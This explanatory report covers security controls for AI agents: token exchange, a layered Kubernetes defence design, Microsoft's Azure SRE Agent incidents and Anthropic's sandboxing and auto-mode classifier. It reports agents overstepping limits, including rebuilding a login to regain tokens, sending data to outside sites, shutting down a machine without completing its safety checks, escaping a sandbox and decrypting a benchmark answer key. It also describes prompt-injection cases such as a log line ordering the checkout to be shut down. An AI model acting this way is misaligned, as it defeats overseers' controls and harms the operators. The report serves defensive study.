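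This rule is the usual remedy for a confused deputy. Suppose a warehouse clerk may order packing materials but may not edit supplier records. If the clerk asks the agent to change a supplier's account number and the agent acts on its own authority alone, the finance system checks only the agent's permissions and makes the change. The clerk has then used the agent to do something they could not do directly. If the agent has to exchange tokens first, the clerk's permissions limit the new token's scope, and the finance system rejects the change.

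The agencies describe a similar case with an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has broad write access and nothing limits it to the insider's own permissions. Under the intersection rule, it could not delete the logs for an ordinary employee, but it still could for an administrator authorised to delete them.

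The fraudulent account change resembles the administrator's case. Both the buyer and the agent are allowed to edit supplier records, so the token permits the change. Token exchange protects the company when the person behind a request lacks the authority for it, but does much less when an attacker plants an instruction during a task the agent is doing for someone who has that authority.

Permissions are harder to limit across a chain of agents. If the procurement agent asks a second agent to check the contract and the second agent calls a third, a token can list the earlier agents, but the standard treats that list as information only and bases access on the subject and the current actor. Permissions therefore shrink at each step only if the authorisation server enforces that. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, says that delegation through a single agent works today, but that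 anyone who depends on deep chains should "expect to pioneer". NIST points to a proposed standard called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original context along the chain and help to narrow permissions at each step. The six agencies would prohibit an agent from starting unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of each grant.

### Is this request allowed now?

The guidance gives a customer-support example of a system that checks permission only at start-up. An agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on stored permission decisions, so the attacker can use it to call sensitive account-management functions. The organisation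 has done little to separate its agents, so the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

The original decision may have been reasonable when the system started, but the stored decision did not change when the attacker took over the component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central policy decision point, a service that decides whether to allow each request as it arrives. For the support agent, this service could check whether the component is still approved, whether the ticket is still open and whether the ticket concerns the account the agent is trying to change.

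Checking every request adds little unless the check uses current facts like these. A check that looks up the same role in the same unchanged table will keep returning the answer it gave at start-up. Tokens can also delay changes to an agent's access. If the finance system relies only on what is written in the token, an agent whose access the company withdraws at noon can keep using a token issued at 11.59 until it expires. Shorter token lifetimes limit the delay, and querying the policy service removes most of it.

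The company can set a fixed rule that a person must approve any change to a supplier's bank account before it takes effect, and that no payment goes to that supplier in the meantime. The finance system then holds the fraudulent change, however the attacker words the instruction.

A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The objection is fair, since the rule about bank accounts covers only one kind of fraud. If the attacker instead told the agent to order twice as many goods from a genuine supplier, the rule would not apply. The company also needs rules for quantities and prices, and a threat framework can help it think of them.

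### Approval and the log

The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the example, the best approver is someone in the finance department rather than the buyer, who may be expecting the invoice and want it paid. The finance system should show the approver the old and new account numbers from its own records, because the attacker's sentence may influence an explanation written by the agent. The approver then phones the supplier on a number already on file before the request arrived. The supplier has not changed banks, so the approver rejects the change.

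Approvals should be rare enough for people to read them, since people who see frequent prompts learn to click "allow". Each approval should apply to one exact transaction. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. If the approver signs a request that includes the account number, the finance system can detect any later change to it. The approval should not pass through the agent's chat window. MCP lets an agent ask its user for extra information during a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use this to request the user's credentials and then impersonate the user.

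When the stakes are moderate, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person. This is probably weaker than it sounds, because the injected sentence may well mislead all the agents if they use the same model and read the same output from the converter.

The log in the original scenario did not reveal the attack because its entries looked like the ordinary work of a trusted agent. A more useful log entry would contain the buyer, the agent, the old and new account numbers, the decisions of the policy service and the approver, and the tool output that the agent read just before its request. After the phone call, an investigator could search for every other request that followed a response from the converter. The agencies add that agents should not be able to write to the logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them.

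The drawback of such detail is volume, and the agencies concede that agents produce very large logs, much of them repetitive. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might record its intent in a form that others can verify, but do not settle on an answer. Even a tamper-proof record would preserve only the agent's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong.

### When separate checks amount to one

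These checks work as separate layers only if no single failure defeats several of them. The simplest way to lose that separation is to share a key. If the procurement, billing and refund agents all use one key, anyone who steals it from the least protected agent gains the access of all three, and no one can tell from the log which agent acted.

Token exchange can create a similar weakness. One signature from the authorisation server covers the buyer's name, the agent's name and the scope in the exchanged token. Anyone who steals the server's signing key can therefore issue tokens with any user, agent and scope. The finance system would accept them, and the answers to the first two questions would both be false.

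An administrator can also be a shared point of failure. If one person can register agents, edit the policy, appoint approvers and delete logs, an attacker with that person's password can get past every check described so far. A company can require two people to authorise these actions, as some plans for protecting model weights do.

Most large organisations also have an identity provider, the service all their staff use to sign in. An attacker who controls it can sign in as the buyer to make a request and as the finance officer to approve it. Suppose three checks each miss 5% of attacks independently. All three would then miss the same attack 0.0125% of the time (0.05³). But if the attacker controls the identity provider in 1% of attacks, and all three checks depend on it, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, which is 80 times higher. Improving any of the three checks would hardly change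 that rate.

Companies still have good reasons to centralise. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable on 18 June 2026, moves consent from the individual user to the identity provider, according to SlashID, a security vendor. An employer can then block an unsuitable connection for everyone instead of relying on each employee to refuse it, but more depends on the identity provider. The central policy service involves the same trade-off, and the company must also decide what agents do if the service goes down. If they stop, as the six agencies' advice on fail-safe defaults implies they should, purchasing stops too. If they carry on, an attacker has a reason to cause the outage.

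The phone call to the supplier is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on any of these systems. The company could get some of the same benefit by keeping its logs under different administrators and by giving approvers hardware keys that the finance system verifies itself.

Working with other organisations adds dependencies that the company cannot see. In another comment on NIST's post, Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argues that an agent inherits its operator's weaknesses, including those in staff, infrastructure and key management. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together, and checking that a signature is valid does not expose them.

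### Where the standards stand

NIST does not yet have a reference design for agent identity. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's post in August was the first in a series, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October.

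The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. By mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* included a summary of the comments and a request for further feedback, but NCCoE had not yet published a draft project description. ("SI" is the government's new term for AI.) NCCoE intends to produce a practice guide for organisations that run their own agents. The concept paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so the first guide may not help a supplier whose customers send agents to its website.

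Government practice is no more advanced. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. However, on 15 September NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) explains that they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

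The rules for MCP are more definite. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the 28 July version, requires the client, which is the agent's side of the connection, to specify the server for which it wants a token. Each server must reject any token that was not issued for it. An attacker who controlled the currency converter would therefore be able to read a token the agent sent there, but not use it at the finance system. The document also recommends, but does not require, that authorisation servers issue short-lived tokens.

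Another rule addresses a confused deputy problem that can arise within MCP itself. Some MCP servers connect clients to another company's service and use the same identity with that service for every client. This may let an attacker obtain a token without the user's consent, so these servers must ask for the user's consent separately for each newly registered client.

MCP also forbids a server to pass on the token it received, so a server that needs to call another service must get a separate token for it. This prevents misuse of the first token, but the second may no longer identify the buyer. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a software engineering article from May, describes an open request for MCP to support explicit token exchange on a user's behalf, and reports that companies are improvising this step in the meantime. The November 2025 version of MCP also had a larger gap, because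 Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional.

### Should an agent have its own identity or the user's?

The six agencies and NIST want each agent to have its own identity. NIST argues that sharing a person's credentials with an agent destroys accountability, because nobody can later establish which of them acted. This is especially serious in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction. Separate identities also let a company shut down a misbehaving agent without locking out its user.

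Many people let the agent inherit the user's identity because doing so has practical advantages. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop under an ordinary user account needs no registry or new keys, and the agent can open any file the developer can. The user's existing limits also apply to the agent automatically. In one respect this is safer than giving the agent a separate identity with broad powers, since the warehouse clerk's agent could not edit supplier records. But the agent also gains every permission the user has, including many that the task doesn't need. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may act for several people within a single task, in which case no single user's identity would be correct.

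A third possibility is to tie an agent's identity to the environment it runs in. Booth and colleagues ask whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, but leave the question open. This has some appeal because a company can change an agent's model, instructions and tools from one day to the next, while the machine or container that runs them is easier to verify. NIST's August post also stresses that the infrastructure greatly affects how anyone can identify an agent. But if several agents share one environment, the environment's identity alone cannot show which of them changed the account number.

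For a company's own agents, token exchange settles much of the disagreement. The agent authenticates and is logged under its own identity, while the user's permissions limit what it can do. This works less well when no user is present. If the procurement agent processes invoices overnight, it may have no current token from a buyer and must act on its own authority. The company should then give it very little authority, such as permission to prepare payments for a person to approve in the morning.

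Consumer agents are the hardest case because a shop can't control how its customers' agents identify themselves, and it may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials for agents that would be tied to their users' identities. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

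## Agents that run servers: ten threats set against seven layers

An agent that manages servers can take a company's whole service offline. Companies have begun to let such agents read alerts, diagnose faults and repair running systems, often on Kubernetes, which is software that runs programs across a group of servers called a cluster. Kubernetes starts or stops copies of each program to match what its operators have specified. People and programs change what runs on the cluster by sending requests to a central interface, the API server.

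*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a layered defence for agents that run servers. The paper sorts attacks and failures into ten classes, drawing on OWASP's work on agents, and checks each class against seven layers of controls. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, published the design in October 2026 without testing it, so its support comes from the paper's reasoning and from sample rules that readers can check.

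### Assuming the attacker controls the agent

The paper's design assumes that once an injected instruction works, the attacker controls which tools the agent uses and every value it sends ("we grant the attacker the agent"). A control therefore counts only if it would still work with the attacker in the agent's place.

Podala Narasimha states this as a principle: the model is not a security boundary. Safety training, instructions in the prompt and classifiers make misbehaviour rarer but don't rule it out. The design also treats as untrusted the agent's own program, everything the agent reads, the code it writes, and tool descriptions from servers outside an approved registry. It treats the API server, the operating system on each machine, the software that enforces policy, and the identity provider as trusted.

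The paper considers five sources of harm, which can combine:

- A1: an attacker plants text that the agent will read, such as a log line or a support ticket.
- A2: an attacker runs or takes over a tool server, and can change its descriptions and replies at any time.
- A3: an attacker influences code that the agent writes and runs, usually by means of A1 or A2.
- A4: an employee with few permissions uses the agent to exceed them.
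- A5: there is no attacker, and the harm comes from a model's mistake or a feedback loop.

Podala Narasimha thinks runaway loops, which fall under A5, are the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary.

Podala Narasimha agrees that models are getting better at resisting injection, but argues that outside controls are still worth having because they limit the damage from the failures that remain and stay in place when a company changes its model. However, blocking internet access breaks tools that fetch documentation, and approvals slow down repairs.

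### Seven layers and the threats they cover

The seven layers are:

1. **Identity.** Each agent and each type of tool server has its own account, with short-lived tokens.
2. **Server rules.** The API server checks what each account may do, then checks the content of the change it requests.
3. **Isolation.** Code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox holds no credentials and puts an extra barrier between the code and the core of the machine's operating system.
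4. **Network.** Egress controls, which are rules on what may leave a system and where it may go, let the agent reach only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up internet addresses.
5. **Gateway.** A program between the agent and its tools checks each call, including the values in it, and can refuse, delay or log it.
6. **Data.** Passwords and keys stay with the tool servers, and each entry in the agent's memory records its source.
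7. **Detection.** Monitors look for unusual behaviour, and staff can disable an agent with one rehearsed action.

Governance applies across all seven layers. It includes human approval, spending limits and rules on how much an agent may do alone. The paper's matrix shows which layers provide the main protection against each threat and which provide only supporting protection.

| Threat | Example on a cluster | Main layers | Supporting layers |
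|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Goal hijack | A log line tells the agent to delete a program | Server rules, gateway, data, governance | Identity, network, detection |
| T2 Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool with a harmful value | Server rules, gateway, governance | Detection |
| T3 Confused deputy | The agent uses its own broad access for a user who lacks it | Identity, server rules | Gateway, detection |
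| T4 Tool supply chain | An approved tool server adds hidden instructions to its description | Gateway | Server rules, isolation, network, detection, governance |
| T5 Hostile code | A generated script breaks out of its container | Isolation, detection | Identity, network |
| T6 Exfiltration | The agent sends secrets to an attacker | Network, data | Identity, gateway, detection |
| T7 Memory poisoning | Injected text enters memory and affects later sessions | Data | Identity, isolation, gateway, governance |
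| T8 Runaway action | The agent restarts the same program again and again | Gateway, detection, governance | Server rules |
| T9 Impersonation | A rogue agent poses as a trusted one | Gateway | Network |
| T10 Untraceable action | Nobody can link a change to a request and an approval | Identity, gateway, governance | Detection |

At least two layers protect against each threat, and at least one main control for each is outside the agent's own process. But the design relies heavily on the gateway, which is a main control for six threats and a supporting control for three more. A flaw in the gateway would leave only the network layer to protect against impersonation.

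Podala Narasimha traces four attacks through the matrix. In one, a tool server that the company approved months earlier changes its description to instruct the agent to fetch a secret and pass it on. The gateway stored a hash of the approved description, so it detects the change and quarantines the server. It would not detect the same instruction in a reply, because the hash covers only the description. The data layer would then have to stop the theft by ensuring that no tool returns secrets.

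In another case, injected text leads the agent to write a script that looks for a token and then attacks the operating system. The sandbox contains no token, a monitor kills any process that tries to open the location where one would normally be stored, and the script cannot download further code. A bug in the isolation software could still let the script escape the sandbox. The third case involves no attacker. An agent keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a faulty database. A limit on repeated changes stops the loop, and the problem is then referred to a person.

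### A log line that tries to close the checkout

The fourth attack starts with an attacker-controlled program in the payments section of a shop's cluster. The program writes a log line with instructions for any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero copies, which would shut the service down.

At the data layer, which comes first, the design splits the agent into a reader and a planner. The reader sees the logs but has only read-only tools, and the planner proposes changes based only on the reader's summary. The reader cannot shut anything down, but it can repeat the attacker's suggestion in its summary, and the planner may follow it. Podala Narasimha appears to count this split as one of three independent barriers to the attack. By the paper's own standard it should not count, because it works only if the planner, which is also a language model, treats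 the summary as data rather than instructions.

If the planner does request zero copies, a fixed rule makes the gateway refuse. A better-informed attacker would request one copy instead, because the sample rule forbids only zero. If the checkout normally runs twenty copies, one could not serve most customers. The gateway would still hold this request, because scaling anything in a production section requires human approval.

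The engineer on call then sees who made the request, the agent's reason, the exact values and a preview of the change. Approval applies to that one call and expires. The review stops the attack if the engineer notices that the change would cut the number of copies from twenty to one. But the attacker may have shaped the agent's reason, and an engineer may be in a hurry during an outage.

The identity layer does little here except make the change traceable. Token exchange would normally limit the agent to its user's permissions, but an automatic alert started this task, so there are no user permissions to apply.

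After approval, a tool server sends the change to the API server. The permission check lets it through because this tool server needs permission to scale programs. Another rule on the API server would reject a change to zero copies, but it allows a change to one.

The network layer gives the agents no direct route to the API server, so the planner cannot skip the gateway. If the attacker has the agent write a script to close the checkout, the isolation layer confines the script to a sandbox with no credentials. Neither layer affects a request that goes through the gateway.

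Finally, the detection layer raises an alert if the gateway refuses several requests in a row. A single approved request for fewer copies looks like routine maintenance and would probably not raise one.

The design therefore blocks the instruction in the log line, but only an attentive engineer could stop a slightly different one. Setting a minimum number of copies for each service would fix this example. Podala Narasimha acknowledges the general problem that a policy can forbid values known to be harmful but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. A hijacked agent could also write misleading summaries or propose subtly harmful code, which only a careful reviewer could catch.

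### Going around the gateway with a stolen token

An attacker who steals an agent's token and finds a network path to the API server can bypass the gateway, including its rules, approvals and rate limits. The server's own rule against scaling to zero still applies.

The reason is that the API server is the way into the cluster for everyone. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 17. Authentication, Authorization, and Admission Control*, every person, program and cluster component goes through it. Switch's *Access Control*, a cloud provider's guide, describes three checks on each request, and the thief's request would meet them in this order:

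1. Authentication succeeds, because the token is genuine and the server takes the thief for the agent.
2. Authorisation succeeds too, if the agent may scale programs.
3. Admission control applies rules to the content of the request. The sample rule covers accounts that belong to agents and forbids zero copies, so the server rejects the request.

Podala Narasimha's rule applies to a thief who uses a stolen token, because the token identifies the thief as an agent. According to the Kubernetes documentation, one rejection at the admission stage rejects the whole request, and the server stores a change only after it has passed every admission check. The server also refuses the request if it cannot evaluate the rule.

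Likewise, if an administrator deletes the server's rule by mistake, the gateway will still refuse to scale anything to zero. The two controls run in different programs at different points, and each works without the other.

The two rules are only partly independent. Only the gateway requires approval, so a thief who bypasses it can cut the checkout to one copy without anyone's consent. Both rules forbid zero copies, but neither would stop a thief from replacing the checkout program with a broken version if the stolen account had permission to update it. One rule still works if the other breaks, but their failures are correlated when an attacker finds something that both overlook.

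A more serious gap in the printed sample is that it covers only accounts in the section of the cluster reserved for agents. In this design, the tool servers hold the Kubernetes credentials, and their accounts are elsewhere. The paper's description of the full system says the rules should cover both sets of accounts, but a team that copied the sample would leave out the ones whose tokens are most useful to an attacker. The paper also suggests letting an agent act under a person's name, so that the API server applies that person's permissions. The request would then probably carry the person's name at the admission stage, and a rule that matches agents' names would not apply.

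One of the paper's proposed experiments could catch mistakes like these. For each control, testers would turn off the layers above it and check that it stops the attack on its own.

### What remains unmeasured

Podala Narasimha's matrix records the author's own judgement. The paper reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and no exercise in which testers attacked the system. It proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would hide injections in logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then compare an agent with no controls, with prompt-level defences only, with each layer alone and with the full set. The results would show how much each layer adds. Testers would also count the approvals that each incident requires.

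The effort involved depends on the cloud provider. Google offers a managed sandbox for agents, and Microsoft offers lightweight virtual machines on its own version of Linux. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, the customer must install and patch the isolation software. Amazon's built-in network rules can't restrict traffic by website name, so the customer needs another product for that.

The agent has to send its context to the model, so any private data in that context reaches the company that runs the model. No provider can close this route out of the system. The network layer has to allow the traffic, and only the data layer can reduce how much private data it contains.

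### Four incidents at Microsoft

Microsoft has been running a similar agent, Azure SRE Agent, for longer. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In one case Microsoft describes, it traced a problem to a single code change that had stopped a cache from working, then submitted two fixes.

In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), two of the company's engineers, describe what went wrong during development and a year in production. They trace the redesign to four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

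| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, it read its own source code, rebuilt the login process and got a researcher to complete it, then saved the new tokens | Moved the control software and credentials to places the agent cannot reach | In use |
| It could not read a screenshot, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition site | Blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations | In use |
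| It found a customer's password in some code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | Removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it | Internal pilot |
| It had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, lost access to the logs after the third, and went ahead because a similar case had been safe | Requires approval for every change, and is building a separate check on risk | Approval in use, risk check unfinished |

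Mehta and Agarwal conclude that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits. This is close to Podala Narasimha's principle, but the incidents give it some practical support. The agent sent data to outside sites, even though its prompt prohibited this, because the network allowed it.

### Moving controls out of the agent's reach

In the original design, the agent's control software ran on the same machine as the code the model wrote. That software chose the agent's tools, enforced policy and fetched credentials. The agent could have inspected, changed or stopped any extra checks on that machine, so Microsoft kept the control software in a trusted system and moved the model's code and tools into a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The two communicate through a narrow interface.

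Tools in the virtual machine still have to log in to other services. Standing credentials, which stay valid and available between tasks, would let the agent work without interruption, but hostile code running alongside it could steal them. Limiting where the machine can connect would not prevent this, because an attacker might send a stolen GitHub token to GitHub, which the agent has to be able to reach.

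Mehta and Agarwal describe a way to let the agent use credentials without holding them. When a tool asks for a password or token, it receives a meaningless reference instead. The tool's request then passes through a proxy outside the virtual machine, which checks that the reference belongs to this call, destination and operation, and has not been used before. If so, the proxy adds a real, short-lived credential to the outgoing request. A script that copied the reference could not use it to open a different repository.

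Podala Narasimha's design also keeps credentials away from the agent, but separate tool servers hold them. It assumes that those servers will never return a secret. Microsoft's third incident suggests that this is hard, because an ordinary command or configuration file can expose a password in plain text, which a filter then has to recognise.

### How much a person should approve

Mehta and Agarwal think human approval is right for serious, irreversible actions, but they object to requiring it for everything because the person would then still be operating the system "one click at a time". They say Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions.

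Mehta and Agarwal want to replace this with a check that runs outside the agent's reasoning and scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Restarting a test machine on current evidence could go ahead, while shutting down a critical one after an incomplete check would wait for a person. The check directly addresses the fourth incident, but it also brings judgement back into a design meant to depend on fixed rules, and they call it the least settled part of their system. An attacker who can plant false evidence may be able to lower the score.

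The product that customers receive can be less strict. Customers set who may use the agent, whether it must ask before acting, and what it can reach, each in a different place. The agent needs both approval and permission to act, but Microsoft's security documentation describes an Autonomous mode that makes changes without asking. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* lists unrestricted internet access as the default but recommends it only for development and testing. A customer who keeps that default lacks the protection that Microsoft adopted after the screenshot incident.

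The agent can also perform operations that its own account lacks permission for, by asking the user to approve them. An approved operation runs with the user's credentials, which the system doesn't keep afterwards. This is convenient, but a hijacked agent could ask an administrator to approve a harmful operation and gain access that its own account was never meant to have.

### Evidence from production

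The four incidents are good evidence that the earlier design was unsafe, but there is less evidence that the new one works. Mehta and Agarwal do not report how many harmful actions the new layers have blocked, how often people approve requests, or how many secrets the pilot filter misses.

Podala Narasimha's design works only if the agent has no route around the gateway and the API server. In Microsoft's fourth incident, the agent shut down the machine by a route that the approval policy did not cover. The engineers later found that the agent could use one tool to perform an action they had blocked in another. A real system gains new routes as its builders add tools, so a team would have to keep looking for them.

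Security researchers and Microsoft have also disclosed serious flaws in the platform around the model. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records one from April, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903* (2026) explains that the service checked whether a caller's token was valid, but not whether the caller belonged to the customer who owned the agent. People from other organisations could therefore watch the agent's commands, conversations and reasoning, and see credentials.

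INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a missing authorisation check with a severity of 9.9. It appeared on 7 August, two weeks before Mehta and Agarwal published their account, which mentions neither this flaw nor the April one. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) lists a third flaw, from 8 October, with a severity of 9.6. It let a user with few privileges gain more by making the service send requests on the user's behalf. Microsoft has fixed this third flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the April flaw a day after its publication and knew of no attacks using it at that time.

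Microsoft says in its security documentation that its design makes credential theft "structurally impossible". The sandbox may well keep credentials from the agent's code, but the April flaw exposed credentials without anyone having to break into the sandbox. Moving controls away from the agent makes the platform that enforces them a more valuable target. Podala Narasimha accepts the same risk for the policy and isolation software in the Kubernetes design.

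Customers can't repair such a platform, but they can limit the permissions of the agent's account. Microsoft says that the agent can run any Azure command those permissions allow, including commands that grant access to other accounts. If the account has read-only access, even an attacker who controls both the agent and its gateway can't use that account to shut down a server.

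## Claude's three products: limiting what an agent can reach

Mehta and Agarwal gave no figures for how well Microsoft's new layers work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more numbers about its own agents and described several attacks that got through. Its *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, covers claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code; Claude Code, an agent for programmers; and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work.

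By May, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would not have done a year earlier. The company divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but each new permission increases that potential damage. Anthropic has therefore put most of its effort into limiting what an agent can reach.

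### Three sources of risk and three places to defend

Anthropic's threat framework is much shorter than ATLAS or the OWASP lists. It has three sources of risk:

- **User misuse:** a user directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. One example is a user who runs a destructive command without understanding it.
- **Model misbehaviour:** the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for.
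- **External attackers:** somebody attacks the agent through its tools, files or network connection. This includes prompt injection and ordinary attacks on the software around the model.

Better models do not necessarily reduce the risk of misbehaviour. Anthropic finds that stronger models misread situations less often but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. They have also worked out which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key.

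The framework also has three places to defend: the environment, the model and the external content that reaches the agent. Engineers can restrict the environment with sandboxes, virtual machines, file restrictions and egress controls. They can defend the model with training, standing instructions and classifiers, all of which are probabilistic. They can also limit the external content and the power of the tools that supply it. Vetting a tool is not enough, because even a sound GitHub connector can load a file that contains hidden instructions.

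The framework is more useful for testing a control a team already has in mind than for choosing one, because unlike SAFE-AI, it does not match each threat to particular controls. The team can ask whether the control would work against all three sources of risk. Keeping passwords out of the sandbox passes this test because it works equally well against a careless user, an inventive model and an attacker.

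### Matching the design to the user

Anthropic chose a different kind of isolation for each product, based partly on how well that product's users could judge what the agent was about to do.

| Product | Typical user | Where the agent's code runs | What the user must judge | What a compromised agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anyone | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | The container |
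| Claude Code | A software developer | A sandbox on the developer's computer | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | The project folder, and anything the user approves |
| Claude Cowork | An office worker | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Which folders and services to connect | Those folders and services |

Claude.ai runs code in a container built with gVisor, software that sits between a program and the server's operating system. The container's files last for one session. This setup limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot open files on the user's computer. The design mainly has to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another, so most of the work before launch was conventional security, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services to each other.

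Claude Code needs access to the developer's files, command line and network to be of much use. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or going online. Anthropic thought this would work because developers can read commands and know, for instance, that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and its contents. But within weeks users were tiring of the prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can read files and write to the project folder without asking, but has no network access by default.

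Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox needs both its file rules and its network rules. Without network rules, a hijacked agent could read the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines and send them to an attacker. Without file rules, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Each set of rules therefore depends on the other, and a serious hole in one may defeat both.

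Office workers are less likely to understand commands. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in .tmp from a folder and its subfolders. Asking a typical Cowork user to approve it would offer little protection. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that has its own operating-system kernel and can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's own password store. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete, and company administrators can restrict which folders staff may share.

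In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. Claude Code has such a program, which determines whether each command runs in the sandbox. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

In the sealed version of Cowork, if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent to help find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the software that directs the agent onto the user's computer, while the code the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine. Anthropic made this change for reliability and judged its effect on security to be minimal, whereas Microsoft made a similar separation to protect its control software.

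Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with databases on the user's computer. This is probably the larger concession, because a local MCP server now runs like any other program the user installs, without the virtual machine's limits. Someone therefore has to judge whether each server is safe. Administrators can do this in a company, but a person using Cowork alone has to do it themselves.

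### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August, yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They evidently do object when a question seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

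The sandbox reduced prompts by 84% in use inside Anthropic. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Anthropic then built auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the human approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without a check.
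2. For anything else, a language model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the same model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans tool output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

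### What the figures measured

| Result | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions | 52 real actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later |
| Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees |
| Auto mode caught 94.3% of attempts to send data out | 1,000 artificial attempts, many of them disguised |
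| Prompt injection succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt, and 5–6% after 100 | Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company |

An agent takes an overeager action when it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent starts deleting the copies that colleagues share. Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions (17%). Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

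The quick check on its own missed 6.6% of these actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the longer check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. An action goes ahead if either check clears it, so adding the longer check can only increase the misses. In the earlier two-layer calculation, by contrast, an attack had to get past both controls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. A user who had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

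Few reviewers seem careful enough to make a 17% miss rate look poor by comparison. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding exercise. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

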